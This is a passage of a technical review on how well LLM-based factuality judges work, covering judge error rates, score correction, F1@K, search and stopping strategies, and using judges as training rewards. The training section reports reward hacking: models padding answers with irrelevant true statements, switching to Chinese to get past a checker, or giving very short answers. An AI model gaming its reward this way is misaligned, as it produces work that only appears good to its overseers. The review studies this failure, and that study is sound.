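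Errors also make good models look more alike. The formula is equivalent to m = (1 − t) + pJ, where J = s + t − 1. Here J is 0.58, so a model whose true accuracy improves from 90% to 95% gains only 2.9 points in measured score.

### Working back to the true share

If s and t are known, the formula can be turned round:

p = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with s and t estimated from a human-labelled sample.

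The correction fails when s + t = 1, because the judge then accepts true and false claims at the same rate and its score doesn't depend on p. Near that point, small errors in s and t produce large errors in p, and even with a reasonably good judge, small errors matter. A reported precision of 81.1% gives p = 95% if s is 0.84, but if s is estimated at 0.79, the formula gives 104%, which is impossible.

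The values of s and t must also fit the claims under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. On these questions, applying one set of error rates to both models could make the less accurate model appear more accurate, with apparent confidence.

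Snippet-based judges face the same problem. Walters and colleagues found that snippets contain the key detail far more often for some subjects than for others, so error rates measured on business news would not help correct a score on medical answers.

### F1@K

VeriScore's combined score, F1@K, counts each false negative twice, because a false negative lowers the number of accepted claims, S, which is used to calculate both precision and recall. Precision is S/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer, and recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the target number of claims.

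As long as S is no greater than K, the score simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

The score is then proportional to the number of accepted claims, so a judge that rejects a fifth of the claims lowers the score by a fifth. Once S exceeds K, recall stays at 1 and rejections lower only precision. The table shows three answers that contain no errors, with K = 20 and a judge that rejects 20% of true claims.

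| True claims in the answer | Accepted | P | R | F1@K | F1@K with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With a perfect judge, the answers with 20 and 30 claims get the same score. With this judge, the longer answer scores higher because its extra claims make up for those wrongly rejected. K does not correct for this because Song and colleagues set it from the number of claims extracted, not the number accepted.

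*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares five training methods and reports that the evidence source, K and the judge model each changed the results more than any of the methods did.

### Four scores for the same model

*FactBench* shows how far judges can disagree. It scores models with its own judge, VERIFY, and with FactScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT, an earlier system that also searches the web. These are the results from 2024 on its hard tier of 532 prompts:

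| Model | FactScore | SAFE | VERIFY | Factcheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o's precision varies by 30 points depending on the judge, while the best and worst models differ by at most about seven points under any single judge. The ranking also changes with the judge, and Gemini comes last under FactScore and SAFE but second under the other two judges.

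False negatives can't account for the whole spread, because the judges also split answers differently. FactScore splits them into very small claims, which can remove the context needed to check each one. Factcheck-GPT often leaves several claims together in one sentence. When it finds no evidence, it relies on its model's stored knowledge, so a failed search doesn't necessarily lead to a rejection.

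FactBench tested all four judges on the same claims, taken from 160 answers that annotators had checked. Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate than VERIFY. The annotators rated 84.6% of the claims it accepted as factual, compared with 75.1% for VERIFY, so leniency alone doesn't explain its high scores, at least on topics its model knew. But VERIFY's scores for whole answers correlated better with the annotators' scores.

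### Rankings and claims that are hard to find

A ranking is fair only if the judge's recall is about the same for every model. Suppose two models are both right 95% of the time, but one mostly states well-known facts and the other adds obscure ones. If the judge's recall is 0.84 for the first model and 0.79 for the second, and t is 0.74 for both, the judge will score them at 81.1% and 76.4%. That gap of nearly five points is larger than GPT-4o's lead over Gemini under any of the four judges.

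FactBench hints at this effect. VERIFY labelled fewer of Llama 3.1 405B's claims unsupported than the smaller 70B model's, but ranked the 405B model lower because it labelled more of its claims undecidable. FactBench attributes this to subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known", which make a claim hard to confirm but not necessarily false.

The selection of prompts may add to the problem. The researchers chose prompts whose original answers had the most claims that VERIFY labelled unsupported or could not decide on. This selects for questions that models get wrong, and also for questions whose correct answers are poorly documented.

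The same doubt applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer answers are less accurate. They prompted GPT-4o for answers of different lengths and scored them with BAFE. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, and on other topics from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. They attribute the drop to the model using its most reliable knowledge first and then having to turn to less reliable knowledge.

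A model could also use the best-documented facts first, in which case BAFE might wrongly reject more of the true claims in longer answers. If 97% of GPT-4o's claims about people are true at every length and BAFE rejects 70% of the false ones, a drop from 96.5% to 92.4% in the share of true claims it accepts would produce the whole decline on biographies. BAFE disagreed with human annotators on 10.7% of claims, so errors of this size are possible, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they become more common in longer answers.

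Their other experiments don't separate the two explanations. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. First sentences tend to give a profession and a date of birth, which are easy both to remember and to look up. Precision also fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, as one would expect whether it was running out of facts it knew or facts that were documented.

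Both explanations may be partly right, since facts that few pages mention are also harder for a model to learn. To separate their effects, people would have to check the rejected claims from short and long answers against the whole web. If a larger share of the long answers' rejected claims turned out to be true, part of the decline would come from the judge.

### Random errors in a training reward

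In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is measured precision and the judge errs at random, two answers with true precision p₁ and p₂ receive average rewards that differ by

J(p₁ − p₂).

The constant 1 − t drops out because it is the same for both answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and uses the same factor J for the strength of the training signal. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model learns in the right direction if J is positive and in the wrong direction if J is negative.

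By this measure, the two FIRE judges would be almost equally good for training. Requiring two searches lowers the reported precision by 4.5 points but lowers J only from 0.58 to 0.56.

Experiments with code suggest that models can tolerate many random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately adds errors to the results of the tests that check a program. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.896 with a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. It fell to 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where J is zero. All the runs used the same random seed, and a best score doesn't show whether the model took longer to reach it.

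### Errors a model can learn to avoid

A snippet-based judge errs more often on obscure facts and on claims with many parts, so a model trained on its scores can learn to avoid such claims. If the reply about the footbridge left out the opening year, its precision would rise from 0.67 to 1, but the reader would learn less.

Gupta and Joshi describe models that found ways around a checker's false negatives in other tasks. One learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. False negatives that arise naturally can also lower the final result. In a study of mathematics training that they review, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A model trained with the faulty checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers repaired these errors.

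In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a faster version of VeriScore, with Google Search, to train Llama-3.1-8B. They tried rewarding precision alone, precision with the number of supported claims, and precision with relevance. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
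|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Without the relevance term, the model scored well by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a similar problem after retraining a version of this method with a tenth of the original training steps. The retrained model included supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of its biographies.

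A judge that often rejects true specific claims would encourage this behaviour, because general facts are easier to find in search results. A perfect judge would too, because general facts are also easier to get right, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from judge errors.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues recognised that the model might learn the judge's quirks, so they used different language models inside VeriScore for training and for the final evaluation. But both versions relied on Google results, so a true claim that the snippets didn't support would probably fail in both. The final evaluation therefore could not show whether the trained model had learned to avoid such claims.

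### A reward that ignores silence

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) changed the judge to look for contradictions between the whole answer and passages from stored web pages. The reward is 0 if the judge finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. They specify in the prompt that information missing from the documents is acceptable if nothing contradicts it.

An all-or-nothing reward needs a rule like this. If the reward required support for every claim, and the judge accepted each true claim with probability 0.84, independently of the others, an answer with 20 true claims would earn the reward only 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). If the reward instead required only that no claim be contradicted, and the judge wrongly marked 1% of true claims as contradicted, the same answer would earn it 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

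The drawback is that false claims can pass when the retrieved evidence doesn't address them. If no retrieved passage gave the footbridge's opening year, the reply would keep its reward whether it gave the correct year, 1974, or a wrong one such as 1947.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward that used the same stored pages. In AlpacaEval, shown in the last column, a language model rates the general quality of answers.

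| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced unsupported claims slightly more than VeriScore did, and answer quality hardly changed. In biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the model dropped uncertain statements and kept correct ones. But their final evaluation, unlike the reward, counts a claim as an error if the retrieved text doesn't support it, so some of the roughly 16 unsupported claims dropped from each biography may have been true.

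Scoring each answer as a whole seems to have contributed to the better answers, along with not penalising claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. In another test, a modified VeriScore reward penalised only contradicted claims and still gave partial credit for the rest. The model again learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. When the binary reward was used with too small a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

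## Do better queries and stopping rules reduce the errors?

Most search fixes either end the search sooner or try to make each round find something new. Ending the search sooner can't supply a missing detail. It can prevent a true claim from being rejected only by keeping out text that would have misled the judge, so its main benefit should be lower cost.

### Stopping when the search repeats

In 2024, Xie and colleagues added a stopping rule to FIRE. A small model, Sentence-BERT, scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and FIRE stops searching when a set number of consecutive queries or results, called the window, reach a similarity of 0.9. Xie and colleagues also tried a prompt that encourages more varied queries once FIRE detects a repetition. They tested both with GPT-4o-mini on the 631 claims from their forced-search experiment.

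| Window | Variety prompt | Search cost | Recall on true claims | Recall on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | no | $0.44 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 2 | no | $0.29 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2 | yes | $0.29 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 3 | no | $0.36 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3 | yes | $0.36 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 | no | $0.39 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 4 | yes | $0.39 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A window of two cut the search cost by a third, or from about 420 searches to about 280 at the stated price. FIRE rejected about five more true claims and caught about five more false ones, so it still gave about 514 correct verdicts.

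The variety prompt did not help. It lowered both recall figures with a window of two and changed them by at most 0.01 with longer windows. But Xie and colleagues tested it only with early stopping, so the search may often have ended before a more varied query could find anything. A general request for variety also doesn't specify which detail is missing.

These rules saved money but did not recover true claims that the judges had rejected. The savings could be larger for SAFE, because FIRE already averaged fewer than one search per claim without the rule.

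### Queries that build on earlier results

A judge can instead read what it has found before writing its next query. VERIFY, the judge in *FactBench*, does this for five rounds. Its designers chose five because that many rounds consistently produced relevant queries, but the relevance of the queries doesn't show how many true claims the later rounds recovered.

*SAGE*, which Badshah, Emami and Sajjad presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tests the idea more directly. Their system grades short answers to questions. In each round, a model writes a query, summarizes the top three snippets, and notes whether the evidence supports the answer and what is still missing. It bases the next query on all earlier queries, summaries and notes. In the footbridge example, the model might note that the sources confirm the designer but give no opening year, then search for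 newspaper reports of the opening.

After three rounds, the judge reads the whole record and gives its verdict. The table shows its agreement with the majority of three human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. AmbigQA has many ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one page. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers.

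| Version | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, snippets only | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three searches with summaries and notes | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Going from one search to three raised agreement by 0.17 on AmbigQA and 0.06 on HotpotQA. With two other search engines, the gain was 0.05 to 0.13. When Badshah and colleagues used the original question as the query instead of letting the model write its own, the judge's F1 score fell in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.12. The wording of the queries therefore mattered, as well as the amount of text the judge read.

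It is less clear how many correct answers the extra rounds saved from rejection, because kappa also rises when a judge accepts fewer wrong answers. Without search, the judge's errors were mostly of that kind. Badshah and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from the notes to the judge no longer accepting an answer when the snippets are irrelevant.

More rounds did not always help. Agreement dipped slightly at two rounds, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to occasional off-topic queries, and fell again at four, which they attribute to redundant and irrelevant evidence. *Verify as You Go* (2026), a paper on a browser extension for detecting fake news, tried one to six rounds on two datasets and also reports the best results at three.

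Poor queries explain only some of the remaining errors. In 100 cases where the system disagreed with the human graders, people classed 13 of 199 refined queries as off-topic. The method is also slow because it calls the model ten times. It takes about 26 seconds per answer, compared with three for a single search. Checking 23 claims one after another would take about ten minutes.

### Sending a repeated query elsewhere

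Ning and colleagues suggest testing whether sustained repetition should trigger a broader query or a different kind of rewording. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) test a similar idea in *DetouR*. When a new query has a Jaccard score of at least 0.8 with an earlier one, their system instead searches for a page linked from one it has already retrieved. If the description of the footbridge linked to a list of Bergen's bridges, the system could search for that list instead of repeating the query about the opening year.

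They tested this with four search agents on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, another set of questions that need several pages. Near-repeats made up 22% of follow-up searches on HotpotQA and 28% on 2Wiki, and almost never found a needed passage that was new:

| New needed passages per search | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Near-repeat query | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any other follow-up query | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Replacing the repeats raised the share of correct answers by only 0.8 points on 2Wiki and 0.3 on HotpotQA. In about 80% of these cases, no available link led to a needed page the agent had not already found. The gains grew to 1.5 and 0.6 points when the system also used links to choose which passages the answering model read.

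A snippet-based judge would probably gain less, because search results rarely include a page's links. In a small test on live web search, where the system had to guess the links from names in the text, the average gain was small. The word-overlap rule can also replace a useful query. Two ten-word queries that differ in one word score 9/11, or 0.82, even if that word is the detail the judge needs.

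### Removing duplicates before judging

Duplicates do the most harm when the judge can read only a limited number of passages. Chen, Shi and colleagues show this with reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge result lists. It scores each passage by summing 1/(59 + r) over the lists that contain it, where r is its rank in each list. A passage ranked tenth in three lists scores 3/69, more than twice the 1/60 of a passage ranked first in only one. Repeated queries therefore raise the scores of old passages, which can push new evidence out of the set the judge reads.

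The answering model received ten passages. With one agent on 2Wiki, the share of questions for which these passages included all the needed evidence peaked after two or three searches, then fell by 10.9 points. With another agent on HotpotQA, the share fell by 5.6 points. After the researchers removed the results of near-repeat queries, the declines shrank to 0.3 and 1.5 points.

A simpler merge takes passages from each list in turn and keeps only one copy of each. Averaged over the four agents, it supplied complete evidence for 59% of 2Wiki questions and 60% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 51% and 52% for rank fusion. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.5 points on 2Wiki and 1.0 on HotpotQA.

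SAFE gives the judge all the snippets from its five rounds, so a duplicate doesn't push out anything else. Removing duplicates would shorten the evidence list and prevent the judge from counting the same text several times, but it would not add the missing detail. It would help more if the judge replaced the duplicates with lower-ranked results.

Comparing snippets by their text is safer than comparing them by page, as it is when counting distinct evidence, because a new query could return the paragraph of the footbridge page that gives the year.

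### Ranking results for new evidence

A search system can also rank documents by what they add to the evidence already found. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the ITER retriever to do this. It reads the current query along with the main question, the agent's reasoning and all earlier queries. During training, it learned to rank new useful documents above useful ones the agent had already opened.

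They compared ITER with an earlier retriever that also learned from agents' search histories but read only the current query. With the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, ITER raised the share of correct answers from 72.0% to 78.7% on the InfoSeek-Eval benchmark and from 43.7% to 49.2% on the harder BrowseComp-Plus. Changing how strongly the training pushed down opened documents had mixed effects:

| Training | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
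|---|---|---|
| Default | 78.7% | 49.2% |
| Without pushing down useful documents already opened | 79.0% | 43.5% |
| Pushing them down more strongly | 80.3% | 46.9% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the whole gain disappeared without this part of the training, while on InfoSeek-Eval it made almost no difference.

Repeated search results can still be useful. In the histories used to train ITER, 27% of the useful visits were to documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent had not yet opened. A judge that searches Google can't retrain Google's ranking, but it could use a tool like the one Chen, Wang and colleagues built to show unseen results first. They used it to collect training data, but not in their final tests, so we don't know how much it would improve the answers.

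### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

A sufficiency check stops the search when the evidence seems good enough for a verdict. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several stopping rules with everything else held fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for papers and collected the relevant facts for 200 claims from five expert databases on molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. It could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" counted as a failure to agree with the experts.

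| Stopping rule | Agreement with experts | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use all four rounds | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| Always "continue", so the agent decides when to stop | 0.69 | 2.9 |
| Random score | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Check by Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| Check by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Check by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| Check by a small network trained for the task | 0.77 | 2.7 |

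The trained check clearly beat the fixed number of rounds, by 12 points, and "uncertain" verdicts fell from about 19% to 11%. But a random score also beat the fixed number of rounds, so not all of that gain came from assessing the evidence. The trained check beat the random score by about seven points, or 15 claims. The check by Qwen did no better than chance, which suggests that a weak model's assessment of its own evidence is a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

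A judge that stops searching too soon can reject a claim just because it hasn't found support. On 406 claims about molecular interactions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with experts 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a single search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the model treating a failure to find support as evidence against the claim.

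Another test ran FIRE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a search engine for scientific papers. FIRE searched until the model was confident, and it agreed with the experts more often than a single search did on four of the five databases. In astronomy, its agreement was 0.70, compared with 0.36 for a single search. On claims about unusual states of atomic nuclei, it did worse than a single search, at 0.08 compared with 0.13, and the best system in the study reached only 0.52.

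### Training agents to search differently

Several groups have trained search agents with rewards that discourage wasted searches. *StepSearch* penalizes retrieving documents already seen and rewards new information, measured by how much closer the latest results come to the needed documents than anything found before. A repeated search therefore earns none of this reward and incurs the full penalty. *SE-Search* (2026) rewards short, varied queries and encourages more searching when the final answer is wrong.

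*SAAS* (2026) tries not to discourage searches that are necessary. For a question that requires searching, its search reward is

−α max(0, N − N_min),

where N is the number of searches in an attempt, N_min is the lowest number in any successful attempt at the same question, and α sets the size of the penalty. The reward applies only if the answer is fully correct. If one successful attempt needed two searches, another that took five would lose 3α, while a failed attempt would lose nothing for searching.

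*QREF* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite an agent's queries. The model's reward compares the needed names and other entities found by the new queries with those found by the originals, and penalises rewrites that return no results.

These methods were designed for question answering and might need changes for a factuality judge. Under the *SAAS* rule, a judge that rejected a false claim after one fruitless search would receive no penalty. It could learn to reject true claims that are hard to document just as quickly. Training examples would need to include such claims, with the sources that confirm them.

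Avoiding repetition doesn't guarantee a good search either. Liu and Zhu found that agents that repeated fewer queries tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.83 between repetition and accuracy. But gpt-oss-120b changed to a new angle in nearly half of its moves and was still the least successful at finding relevant documents.

### A second search on two benchmarks

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a search procedure like FIRE's with a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model read three passages and could then give a verdict or request another search, which returned eight passages. The researchers used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 climate claims from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts.

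| What the model read | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Results of one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Results of one or two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The correct evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Allowing a second search led to six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. Both differences are small, and part of the gain on AVeriTeC may have come from reading eight passages instead of three. The search ranked stored documents by the words they shared with the claim, so a web search engine might have done better.

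The gap between 47.6% and 87.3% on AVeriTeC shows how much useful evidence the two searches missed. The model's own check for sufficient evidence also failed often. The model got 33 of the 63 claims wrong but requested a second search for only 16, so at least 17 errors were on claims for which it had judged one search sufficient.

The model did much better on AVeriTeC with no evidence than with the search results. As with FIRE's forced searches, it may have relied on incomplete passages instead of what it learned in training. On ClimateCheck, the model reached only one more correct verdict with the correct evidence than with the claim alone, so a better search could improve little there.

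### When another search can help

Another search can rescue a true claim only if the missing detail is somewhere the search engine can find it, the new query brings it up, and the judge then accepts the claim. Let u be the share of true claims whose key detail is missing from the evidence list, f the share of these for which some search could find it, and h the chance that the next query does. With a and b again standing for the shares of true claims that the judge accepts with and without the detail, one more search raises recall on true claims by

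u × f × h × (a − b).

With u = 0.4, f = 0.5, h = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the gain is 4.2 percentage points. Repeating a query and getting the same snippets gives h = 0 and no gain. A lenient judge with b = 0.7 gains only 1.2 points, because it already accepts most true claims without the detail. If the extra text also led each judge to reject another 2% of true claims, the judge with b = 0.2 would still accept more true claims than before, but the lenient judge would accept fewer.

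Another search would probably help with the *City of God* claim, because BAFE's differently worded query found the number. It is less likely to help with a broad claim, such as the one about Antonio Gasalla's stage career, or with a claim that nobody has written about. It also doesn't help when a judge already has the evidence and misreads it, which is one reason the extra search procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tested recovered so little accuracy.

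## Does it help to read whole pages or to allow an undecided verdict?

Instead of searching again, a judge whose snippets lack the key detail can open the pages behind them, or leave the claim undecided rather than reject it. Reading pages takes more processing and can bring in misleading text. If the judge leaves claims undecided, the scoring method still needs a rule for counting them.

### Wikipedia first, then one search

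BAFE, the judge that Zhao and colleagues built, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, GPT-4o-mini rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own, and BAFE then searches Google once. BAFE rejects only claims that fail at both stages.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on the 786 claims mentioned earlier, which came from 18 biographies written by three language models. They treated the majority vote of the three annotators as the correct label.

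| Judge | Claims matching the majority vote | Agreement | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 550 | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 664 | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 702 | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE judged 38 more claims correctly than SAFE, or about two per biography, at a seventh of the cost. With only 18 biographies, a few people with poor web coverage could account for much of that gap. The gap is also smaller than the 101 claims on which the annotators disagreed with one another. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 disagreements and attributed only 24% to annotators' mistakes. Most were about how to interpret the claim, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it against outside threats.

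The gap can't be attributed to fewer duplicates, because BAFE also reads Wikipedia first, takes five results per query instead of three, reads their titles, deletes Google's "Missing:" notes and has no filter for irrelevant claims.

BAFE's first stage follows FActScore's method, and its second stage, one Google search, can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. If the first stage gave the same verdicts as FActScore, BAFE's net gain of 152 correct verdicts over FActScore means that the search corrected the verdicts on at least 152 true claims, or 19% of all the claims. The number could be higher, because any false claims that the search let through would have reduced the net gain.

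### Two chances to accept a claim

BAFE checks a claim a second time only if Wikipedia doesn't support it. The second check can remove false negatives but can also add false positives.

Suppose the Wikipedia stage accepts 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Suppose the search then accepts 75% of the remaining true claims and 20% of the remaining false ones. Together, the two stages accept 92.5% of true claims and 24% of false ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the answers are:

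| True claims out of 100 | Errors with Wikipedia alone | Errors with both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 20.7 |

The second stage removes most of the errors for a model that is usually right, but doubles them for one that is usually wrong. The agreement rates that Zhao and colleagues report combine accepted false claims with rejected true ones, so they don't show how many false claims BAFE accepted as a result of rejecting fewer true ones.

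### Choosing passages from whole pages

Wikipedia has no page on many subjects. FaStfact (Wan et al., 2025) instead downloads the pages that a web search returns. These pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with about 24 for a snippet. Five pages for each of 17 claims would come to about 600,000 words, so FaStfact cuts the pages into overlapping passages and gives the judge only those that best match the claim.

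It chooses passages with BM25, a standard formula that ranks text mainly by the words it shares with a query. As with snippets, this can miss a sentence that gives the answer in different words. But a passage is longer than a snippet, so it is more likely to include both the answer and a neighbouring sentence that names the subject.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's ten snippets contained growth figures for scattered years, and it returned "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a table of yearly sales, from which the judge calculated growth of 59% in the first year and 14% in the last, and it labelled the claim refuted. FaStfact's verdict is more informative, but because the claim was false, a score with two labels would count both verdicts as correct rejections.

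The example also shows that reading whole pages doesn't prevent repetition. FaStfact gave the judge ten passages, but eight came from one web page and two from another. Several repeated the same sentences. One included the impossible statement that manufacturers shipped 43 billion smartphones in 2023, although the table on the same page lists sales of 1.34 billion for that year.

To compare FaStfact with other judges, ten annotators checked 400 answers from four models. Wan and colleagues scored the answers with a variant of F1@K that takes the target number of claims from the annotators and penalises too many supported claims as well as too few. The annotators' labels gave a score of 0.792.

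| Judge | Score | Distance from the annotators' score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 0.195 | 4,480 |

FaStfact came closest, but it did so by scoring lower. If it had mainly avoided rejecting true claims, one would expect a higher score. Because recall can't exceed 1, SAFE's score of 0.960 means it accepted at least 92% of its claims on average, whereas the annotators judged only 76% of theirs to be supported. SAFE may have been too lenient on these answers, or it may have extracted many trivial, easily supported claims.

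The test also favours FaStfact, because the annotators produced their labels by correcting its claims and verdicts. An error they overlooked would count as agreement. Many of FaStfact's verdicts also don't depend on pages, since it searches only when its model is unsure. For GPT-4o's answers, that model judged about 66% of the claims from memory. Wan and colleagues tested how much of an answer the model should read when extracting claims, but they did not compare pages with snippets while keeping everything else the same.

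### Pages and snippets with the same judge

Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2026. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, read either snippets or the best passages from five downloaded pages. Switching from ten snippets to passages slightly lowered the judge's recall on supported sentences and reduced the share of unsupported sentences it rejected from 16% to 9%.

The results changed when the judge could check each part of a sentence and search again for anything it couldn't settle:

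| Evidence | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ten snippets | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Twenty snippets | 90.7% | 43.2% |
| Passages from five pages | 89.7% | 41.4% |

Pages raised recall on supported sentences by less than one point and lowered it on unsupported ones by more than ten. Twenty snippets did slightly better than pages on both measures. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results with pages to irrelevant text. But the pages came from only five results, and BM25 may have picked the wrong passages, so pages might do better with a different selection method.

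They also re-ran FaStfact and VeriScore on sentences from FaStfact's own benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, on the 2,468 sentences that both judges covered, the two recall figures averaged 0.65 for FaStfact and 0.74 for VeriScore. With GPT-5.1, FaStfact did better than VeriScore on all five parts of the benchmark, but it gave verdicts on fewer sentences in each. On one part it covered 34%, against VeriScore's 83%. Which design does better therefore seems to depend on the model that runs it.

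In this test, FaStfact also used only about a quarter fewer tokens than VeriScore, whereas Wan and colleagues reported three quarters fewer.

Longer sources can make the judge's task harder even when they contain the answer. Niwa and colleagues tested six models on their Japanese dataset, and scores fell when the models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source instead of reading a given passage.

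### When a model can open the page itself

Instead of downloading every page, a system can let the judge decide which ones to open. In October 2026, Walters and colleagues reported on models given this choice. They used a set of facts that had changed in 2026, so a model that relied on memory or an old article would give an outdated answer.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, but Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Luna answered 54% of such prompts without opening a page when it used its own web search.

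Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same saved search results and a tool for opening pages. Answers were outdated in 87 of 1,366 cases (6.4%) when the model opened no page, and in 8 of 632 (1.3%) when it opened a page and cited it.

This difference doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because the models chose when to open them. They may have done so more often for easier questions, or the better models may have opened more pages. Across models, opening pages was only weakly linked to accuracy. Across all prompts, gemma-4-31b skipped the pages in 65% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in only 3%, yet their accuracy on one type of question was nearly the same, at 92.0% and 92.4%.

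A second test gives stronger evidence. Three models checked outdated claims about which club an athlete played for, first with the list of search results and then with the right Wikipedia page already in the prompt.

| Model | Outdated claims accepted from search results | Outdated claims accepted with the page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
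| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

In all 14 of its failures, gemma-4-31b had not opened a page. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, still accepted eight outdated claims when it had the correct page. Walters and colleagues examined such failures layer by layer and found that the new club ranked above the old one in the intermediate layers but below it again in the final layers.

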